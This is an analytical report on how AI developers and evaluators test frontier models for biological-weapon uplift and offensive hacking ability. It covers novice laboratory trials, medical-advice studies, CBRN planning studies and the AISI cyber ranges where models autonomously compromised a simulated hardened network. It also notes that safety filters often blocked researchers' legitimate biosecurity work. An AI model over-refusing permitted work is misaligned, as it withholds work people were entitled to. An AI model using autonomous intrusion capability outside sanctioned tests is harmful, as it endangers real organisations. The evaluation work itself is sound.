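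Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution because, it said, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible." It had not concluded that the model had the dangerous capability. Under this rule, a developer can act once a model no longer fails the easier tests that used to reassure the developer, without first running a test as demanding as the threshold. The earlier Claude 3 Opus had not reached even Anthropic's most conservative warning levels.

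Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests showed the danger was plausible. They were less satisfied with what the company published. In one trial, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean scoring 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. Readers couldn't check this because Anthropic didn't publish the scale. Even so, Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini described four. Ho and Berg found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

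By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic thought ruled out CB-2. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

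Uncertainty was enough to trigger stronger safeguards in 2025 but not CB-2 in 2026. Differences in the evidence may justify this. Anthropic lacked good grounds for ruling the capability out for Opus 4, but it can point to specific failures of judgment in the newer models. The practical stakes are also lower, because the public versions already have biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser ones.

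Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the verdict. If feasibility scores rise from 3 to 5 out of 10, Anthropic could call that either a modest improvement or a crossing of the threshold. The STREAM reporting standard addresses this serious problem by checking whether developers state which results would rule a capability in or out. Zvi also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

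*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic also relies heavily on "human-intensive evaluations" for its CB-2 decision. It found that the newest automated CB-2 test, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, and recruiting and briefing dozens of specialists at that pace is difficult. If the company can't keep doing so, it will have to rely more on automated tests or on assuming that a new model resembles the last one.

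### Do question tests exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics argue that the main obstacles to making a biological weapon are physical. Much laboratory skill comes from hands-on practice and can't be fully taught in writing. Anyone making a weapon also needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire secretly. If these obstacles stop nearly everyone, a model that answers every test question correctly may add very little risk.

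Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely measure either obstacle. They reply that virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, so a good score on VCT should still change the mind of anyone who thought models lacked all practical know-how.

How much a model helps depends on the person using it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the person has a workable plan and can carry it out. A novice might have a 10% chance of getting the plan right and a 2% chance of managing the physical work, which gives a 0.2% chance of success. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% raises the overall chance to 1.6%, which is eight times higher, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. For someone with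 laboratory training and a 50% chance of managing the physical work, the same improvement raises the overall chance from 5% to 40%. Trained people may need less help with the plan, so their real gain could be smaller. The physical obstacles are therefore a good reason to doubt that a model could turn a complete beginner into a weapon-maker, but a weaker reason to dismiss its effect on people who are already nearly capable.

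SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people of this second type. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). The case suggests that tests for CB-1, which concern people with basic training, won't capture every kind of misuse that worries developers. It doesn't show that anyone was close to making a weapon, because the quoted phrase covers a wide range of conduct.

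The other reply to the sceptics is that waiting for direct proof is dangerous. An attack would provide evidence only after people had died, and even then investigators might struggle to show that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without AI. SecureBio argues that wrongly declaring a model safe does far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous. If missing a real danger were 100 times as harmful as adding unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards worked, adding them would make sense whenever the chance of danger was above 1%.

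This argument is convincing for safeguards that have small downsides and are easy to reverse, such as filters on biology questions. It is less convincing for halting development, which has much larger downsides and therefore a higher break-even probability. Filters can also hinder researchers, however. Lee and colleagues found that models and their filters often blocked the team's own biosecurity work, particularly tasks involving viral proteins.

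Precaution alone would justify restricting any model, because nobody can prove that a model is completely safe. Developers still need tests that some models fail, so that they can tell which models don't need the safeguards. WMDP and LAB-Bench served this purpose for earlier models. The feasibility scores in Anthropic's expert exercise now serve it for CB-2, so it is important for the company to say in advance how high a score would change its verdict.

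## When the claim is about people using AI, do the model's own scores predict the result?

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold concern what a novice could do with a model's help, but most tests score the model alone. These tests don't measure whether the novice can ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out.

A person who compares several models' answers and checks them online may also do better than any of the models. A model's own score could therefore be too high or too low to predict what a person achieves with it. The direct way to find out is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare their results.

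### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. One of its senior authors, Righetti, had proposed a "gold standard" trial of novices two years earlier. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

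Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to produce but not how. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

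| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among people who stayed for the full trial | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the bottom row is statistically significant (p = 0.025, compared with 0.059 for the row above). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement and so reach significance more easily. The group with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner and was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

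Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could plausibly have made success less likely. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

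The trial doesn't establish whether models gave novices a moderate advantage. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. A trial can be too hard, just as a benchmark can be too easy, because the results hardly distinguish the groups when nearly everyone fails.

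The result counts against a very large effect. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a warning sign in one of its trials for Claude Opus 4, and five is well outside both the interval for a typical task and the one for the core sequence (0.24 to 2.62). This trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what these novices could do in eight weeks, but it doesn't prove that the models gave them no help.

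The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so even the few participants who finished never had to combine the parts into one project. In that respect, the trial was easier than the end-to-end work the claim is about. But it may understate what a determined person could do, since 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis.

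### Was the model or the user at fault?

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. They also note that both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual technique better by watching it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

But much of the models' advice was wrong. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their benchmark scores on questions about assembling DNA, yet the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials for that task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, another senior author, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly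 produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations, and their findings support him. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also reports that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

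If novices received good advice but couldn't use it, no test of the model alone could have predicted their failures. If the advice was wrong, such a test could have predicted them, provided its questions were like the ones novices ask. Testers could put the novices' recorded questions to each new model and have specialists grade the replies, which would cost far less than another trial. They still wouldn't learn whether a novice would follow better advice correctly, or what the novice would have asked next after a different reply.

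### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more when the whole task took place on a computer ("in silico"). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several mid-2025 models and others with the internet only. The table gives four of the results.

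| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments (part of ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In the top two rows, novices with models also beat internet-only experts, who scored 22.2% and 31.0%. The exception is Long-Form Virology, where the difference was not significant. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, so there was less for a model to find.

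Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. By their own estimate, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Only ten participants, none with a science or engineering background, did all the written and multiple-choice work, switching between the two conditions from task to task. The results therefore cover many questions but provide less evidence about how much novices differ from one another.

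The results of this study and the laboratory trial probably differ because a novice working on a computer can submit the model's finished answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to carry out the work it describes, where a small error can ruin days of work.

Even on computer-based tasks, the models' own scores poorly predicted what people achieved with them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%, which means many participants would have done better by copying a good model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices using models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%.

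Models have improved a lot since then. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Those figures don't show what novices would now score with the models' help. In DualChem, a more recent comparison in chemistry, graduates using AI scored close to the models' average but well below the best model. No trial of novices using 2026 models for practical laboratory work appears to have been published.

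### Medical advice for the public

The widest gap between a model's score and its users' results comes from medicine, where models now get nearly perfect marks on licensing examinations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of the public benefit from the models' medical knowledge. They preregistered the study and recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios and had to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

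On their own, the three models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Neither figure was better than the control group's. Bean and colleagues say people are better off with online searches or their own judgment.

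The models' scores didn't even predict which of the two jobs users would be better at. Alone, the models were much better at naming the condition than at choosing the action, but their users were better at choosing the action. One likely reason is that the models working alone received the full written description, while users had to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick out the right suggestion from the reply.

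Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, replacing the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated conversations did not predict the failures that occurred with people. A developer who wants to replace a human trial with simulated novices would therefore need to show that they make the same mistakes as real ones.

All three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask for missing symptoms more often, which could narrow the gap, but only repeating the trial with current models would show by how much. The participants were also imagining an illness they had read about, and people who are really ill may describe their illness better or worse. Even so, the trial is much larger than the biology trials, and it shows that a model can have near-perfect knowledge and still give its users no measurable benefit.

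### Amazon's test of written attack plans

Nobody can run a trial in which participants carry out an attack, so Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had participants write plans instead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) sets criteria for who counts as a non-expert, what a plan must cover and how large an improvement has to be. The team applied these criteria to an unreleased model with about 530 participants (the paper gives a total of 527, but its group sizes add up to 531).

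- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment group had the model from the start and also attended only once.

Comparing the treatment group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans shows whether the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps them improve an existing plan. Specialists rated each part of the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which plans had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount and at least 10% of its range.

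| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Ratings that put the model's instruction at expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

The chemical and radiological rows show that rating a model's instruction can't replace measuring its effect on people. The specialists rated the instruction almost equally well in both, but only the radiological plans improved enough to exceed the criteria. Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological result, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when they retested it.

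The rule for material uplift is strict enough that it could miss a real effect. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch but did little for existing plans would not meet it. The researchers also applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison when there are many. But requiring both comparisons guards against a weakness in the second one. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work.

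The quality of a plan is only a proxy for the success of an attack. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans and that the experts' ratings were projections. The experts also disagreed widely. For the biological plans written with the model's help, technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, while terrorism and security specialists put it at 19.6%. The study uses the lower figure, which is below its 4% threshold for that criterion, although the higher figure exceeds it.

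Plans written with a model may also look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models wrote longer answers with more explicit steps, which a grader scoring completeness could easily reward. But a plan may not show whether its writer can complete the work. In the laboratory trial, participants with models got further through the steps and ordered materials sooner, but they did not complete the core sequence more often.

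### Scoring how closely a proxy resembles its target

Testers can't avoid proxy tasks, so it would help to know how much they can learn about the real task from a given proxy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Each task would be described by 18 numbers, covering features such as its complexity, the chemistry or biology it requires, the tools involved and how easily others could detect it. These descriptions resemble the demand profiles that Zhou and colleagues give to test items, but they also cover resources and risk. A formula then combines the numbers for the proxy and the real task into a similarity score, giving more weight to the features that matter most in that field.

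The next step would be to learn how similar two tasks must be for one to serve as a proxy for the other. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, check how often the result on one predicts the result on the other, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates similarity to the probability that a proxy is valid. In the worked example, a safe protein chemistry task has a similarity of 0.78 to planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials, and the curve gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

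Vaccaro and colleagues chose the values in the task descriptions and the curve for illustration rather than estimating them from data, and they say that the method still needs validation. With these values, a proxy with no similarity at all would still have a 68% chance of being valid. They also give two different standards for validity. In the main text, a proxy must explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, while in the appendix it needs a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

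Validating the method would be difficult even with better numbers. Researchers can measure both tasks in a pair only when both are safe, so they would have to assume that the relationship also holds for the dangerous tasks they care about. The example list of features also omits manual skill, though the need for it may be why novices gained so much less in the laboratory than on a computer. The proposal is still useful because testers would have to write down how their proxy differs from the target before relying on it.

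A more immediately practical suggestion from Vaccaro and colleagues is to report results for people alone, the model alone and the two together. They define uplift as the result for people with the model divided by the result for people alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices' uplift was 27.7 ÷ 5.1, or about 5.4. Comparing the combined result with the model's own shows whether people added to what the model could do or lost part of it.

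The ratio becomes unreliable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. But if the group has 30 people who each have a 3% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that all of them fail. Researchers should therefore report the number of successes next to the ratio.

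### Slow trials and the choice of participants

Critics object that the results of human trials are out of date by the time anyone reads them. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Larger trials would take even longer to organise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

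Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to forecast uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passes a set level. This is close to SecureBio's idea of "correlates of uplift", and both have too few trials to draw on. The nine evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' review use different tasks and often don't report how many people took part. Even for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of Anthropic's trials on planning how to acquire biological weapons found different uplifts, 2.1 and 1.5. Anyone forecasting from such data could easily mistake noise for progress.

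Until there are more trials, researchers can learn more from each one by counting the steps that participants complete, as Hong and colleagues did. This reveals differences that don't appear in a count of finished projects. But reaching an earlier step is easier than finishing, so it is weaker evidence about who could finish.

Another common objection is that trials study the wrong people. People with laboratory training can ask better questions, spot bad answers and carry out good ones, so they may reach a dangerous level of ability before novices do. There is little direct evidence for this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for 50 biology experts and by 0.25 for 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit for growing cells, though all their participants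 had relatively little experience.

Gupta and colleagues argue for leaving experts out because experts could already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect, and because safety policies are mostly about whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. The first argument is weak, because comparing experts with and without the model would account for what they already know. The second is right for thresholds such as CB-1, but it doesn't apply to CB-2 or to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about experts creating new threats. A trial of novices can't rule out that a model meets either of those.

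Trials should therefore recruit the people named in the threshold. For the upper thresholds, those people are specialists, as in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2. Unlike that exercise, the trials should randomly assign some of the specialists to work without the model.

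## How are hacking tests built to match the danger threshold?

Hacking tests can come much closer to their danger threshold than biology tests can. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking concerns a model working without people, while the lower biological thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help, so testing those properly takes human participants. Testers can also build a company network and let a model attack it, but nobody could responsibly run an equivalent test with a pathogen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest hacking test, and OpenAI's models beat it on its first use.

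### What Critical adds to High

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to an attacker. The worry is that existing kinds of attack would become far more common.

The Critical threshold is mainly concerned with new kinds of attack, which OpenAI considers the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates two conditions for reaching the threshold, and a model has to meet only one.

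- The zero-day condition is that the model can, "without human intervention", find zero-days of every severity and build exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.
- The novel-attack condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it has only a broad goal.

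The High threshold already includes whole operations, so a test for the Critical threshold needs more than a start-to-finish attack. For the novel-attack condition, the target must also be well protected, the model must work out its own way in, and the testers must give it no help beyond the goal. For the zero-day condition, the model must succeed against many important systems, so one flaw in one program isn't enough.

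The definitions leave testers a lot to decide. They don't list the protections that separate a "hardened" target from a "reasonably hardened" one. In December 2025, OpenAI explained High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds much like the zero-day condition for Critical. If the two mean the same thing, the levels differ mainly in how many systems the model can break, how important those systems are and whether a person helps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, says the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. The definitions may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework now that models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

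### What each form of test leaves out

| Form of test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answer questions about computer security | Attacking anything |
| Isolated puzzles | Break one small system that is weak by design | Linking many steps, and getting past defences |
| Known flaws in real software | Turn a reported flaw into a working exploit | Finding the flaw |
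| Unknown flaws in real software | Find a flaw nobody has reported and exploit it | The rest of an attack on an organisation |
| Simulated network with a planted route | Carry an attack through to its goal | Finding a route that nobody prepared |
| Simulated network without a planted route | Find a route and carry the attack through | Real users, and usually human defenders |

The isolated puzzles are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the test-taker breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The test-taker knows there is something to find, as with an error planted in a laboratory protocol. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest that the training company Hack The Box held in April 2025. AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams,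 but people did far better on the final, multi-step challenges.

Hack The Box sells a more realistic test environment, so it has a commercial reason to point out this gap. But AISI had reached a similar view of the puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes them as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network. AISI had first adapted public puzzles, then moved to building its own networks.

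Puzzle scores also rose quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. It was sensible to treat an easy test as a warning, but the 76% score could not establish that a model was High, because solving puzzles doesn't require keeping an operation going inside a defended organisation.

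By late 2025, the security firm Armadin had dismissed the public hacking benchmarks as saturated. Its co-founder David Slater said its agents beat all of them within four weeks, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it is not a neutral source, but OpenAI's results with known flaws also show a benchmark becoming saturated.

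GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text.

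During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, although the test required only known flaws. This was evidence of the more demanding ability, but testers can't rely on getting it by chance. A model that uses only the flaws it is given might still be able to find others.

The security company Irregular directly tests whether AI models can find unknown flaws. Its FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates at four levels of difficulty.

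| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's improvement is large, but the difficulty labels don't reliably predict how hard a challenge is for models. Sol did slightly better as the label rose from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Only the Elite level was clearly harder than the others. Astra's failure there shows that some targets were still beyond the model, but it doesn't rule out that Astra meets the zero-day condition, which requires success on many hardened systems rather than all of them.

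Irregular also ran easier kinds of test on the same two models. Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a whole attack including recovery from setbacks, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Counting a challenge as solved after one success is lenient, so the isolated-challenge result isn't directly comparable with the CyScenarioBench average. Still, someone who had seen only the isolated challenges would have thought Astra was close to the limit of what hacking tests can measure, when the tests on real systems could still measure much greater capability.

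### The Last Ones

AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on what AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as "a small, weakly defended company network". The attack follows a 32-step route that AISI planted and estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

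Counting steps let AISI track progress while no model could finish, although a model with a high average may still never reach the end. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which leaves a wide 95% confidence interval for its success rate, from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate could be enough for an attacker who can start again after a failure, since five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

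The Last Ones is a much better match for a claim about network attacks than any puzzle, because the model has to carry out the whole attack. But its network is weakly defended, which makes it an easier target than the "reasonably hardened" ones in the definition of High, let alone those in Critical. And since AISI had prepared a route, a model could succeed without devising a novel strategy. OpenAI had begun treating a model as High in February, two months before any model finished the range, so it clearly wasn't waiting for a pass on a test like this one. That is consistent with the definition, because a model can also be High if it automates the discovery of flaws.

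### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. As Help Net Security explains in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated defences on the machines.

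The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain an administrator's credential in the research section. AISI told them the goal but gave no hints, and it had not planted a route to the goal. The table shows the results alongside OpenAI's own ratings. The rating for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI, the one for GPT-6 Astra from *Path to Astra*, and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra from the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

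| Model | OpenAI's rating | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Succeeding in all 12 runs implies a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, but only for this network.

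If testers don't plant a route into the network, a failure is hard to interpret. Had all three models failed, the network might have had no way in, like the river-crossing puzzles that Apple's researchers set without noticing that they had no solution. Because the Astra models showed that a way in exists, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much better evidence that it lacks the ability.

The results also match OpenAI's ratings, since the High model failed and the two Critical models succeeded. This is encouraging, but three models from one developer are a small sample. A test can separate two models even when the real threshold lies above or below both.

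### Does Zero Energy support the Critical label?

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months earlier, largely on evidence about the zero-day condition. In expert-led assessments, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. This is strong evidence that it can break difficult targets. There is weaker evidence that it can do so across many critical systems, as the condition requires, because OpenAI describes only these two assessments and the V8 test. OpenAI also summarizes the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention", and it doesn't explain how much the experts helped.

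Zero Energy is more relevant to the novel-attack condition. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) aims to test whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a company network with an expert-reviewed security design. AISI limits its main conclusion to the same scope, finding that the two Astra models can, without human help, compromise a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path.

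AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This support is much weaker than independently establishing the rating. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, links the support to how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The same report quotes AISI as calling the findings evidence of substantial progress that people should interpret with nuance.

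The models' behaviour is the best evidence of novelty, and nobody helped them during the runs. But their goal was narrower than the "high level desired goal" in the definition. "Obtain this credential" specifies exactly what counts as success, while a model instructed to steal the company's research would have to work out what to look for and where.

The starting position is a more serious problem, because a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models still had no login details, and security testers often start inside a network deliberately, on the assumption that some attacker will eventually get that far. But the test left out part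 of the end-to-end attack that the condition requires. The mistake matters less for comparing the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

The target was also less hardened than AISI wanted. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. One of them protected stored credentials, which could matter a lot when the goal is to obtain a credential. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they may have contained flaws that a company with current updates would have fixed. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most real organisations use cloud services for at least some of their security and logins.

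No security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. The Astra models therefore look equally good by number of successes, although one typically needed nearly three times as long. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the attack in each hour. A 15.4-hour run would have a 45% chance of going unnoticed, and a 42.6-hour run an 11% chance. Real detection doesn't work at a constant rate, and a model that knew about the defenders might behave more cautiously. A range with defenders would measure speed and stealth, which Zero Energy barely tests.

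AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This is the right choice for a claim about capability, but it means the result doesn't show what ordinary users can do with the public versions. Those safeguards may not protect people for long. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, expects models with published weights to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI reporting that they lag the leading models by four to six months.

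Other conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and AISI notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results. AISI regards these results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy is good evidence that these models can take over a well-designed network when they start inside it and nobody is watching. That nearly meets the novel-attack condition. But a model needs to meet only one condition to be labeled Critical. GPT-6 Astra's exploits against a hardened browser and operating system make that label reasonable, even if the published evidence doesn't show that it can break many such systems.

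The test better matches a claim about ordinary companies. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Many of those networks are probably less well designed than Zero Energy, though their size and clutter could create difficulties the simulation lacks. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence from outside tests, although Astra was not involved. Haigh doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

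### What a realistic test costs

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability during the year, but the models still exceeded them.

It is difficult to build harder tests as quickly as models improve. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, AISI built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Even if AISI had started building Zero Energy on the day Mythos Preview succeeded, a model that could beat it would have arrived at about the time it was ready.

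If a range takes five months to build and should then last a year, its designers have to make it too hard for models that will appear 17 months after they start. They would need to know how much harder to make it, and AISI's forecast shows that even specialists can get this badly wrong. They could make the network extremely secure, but then there might be no way in, and they would learn nothing from every model failing.

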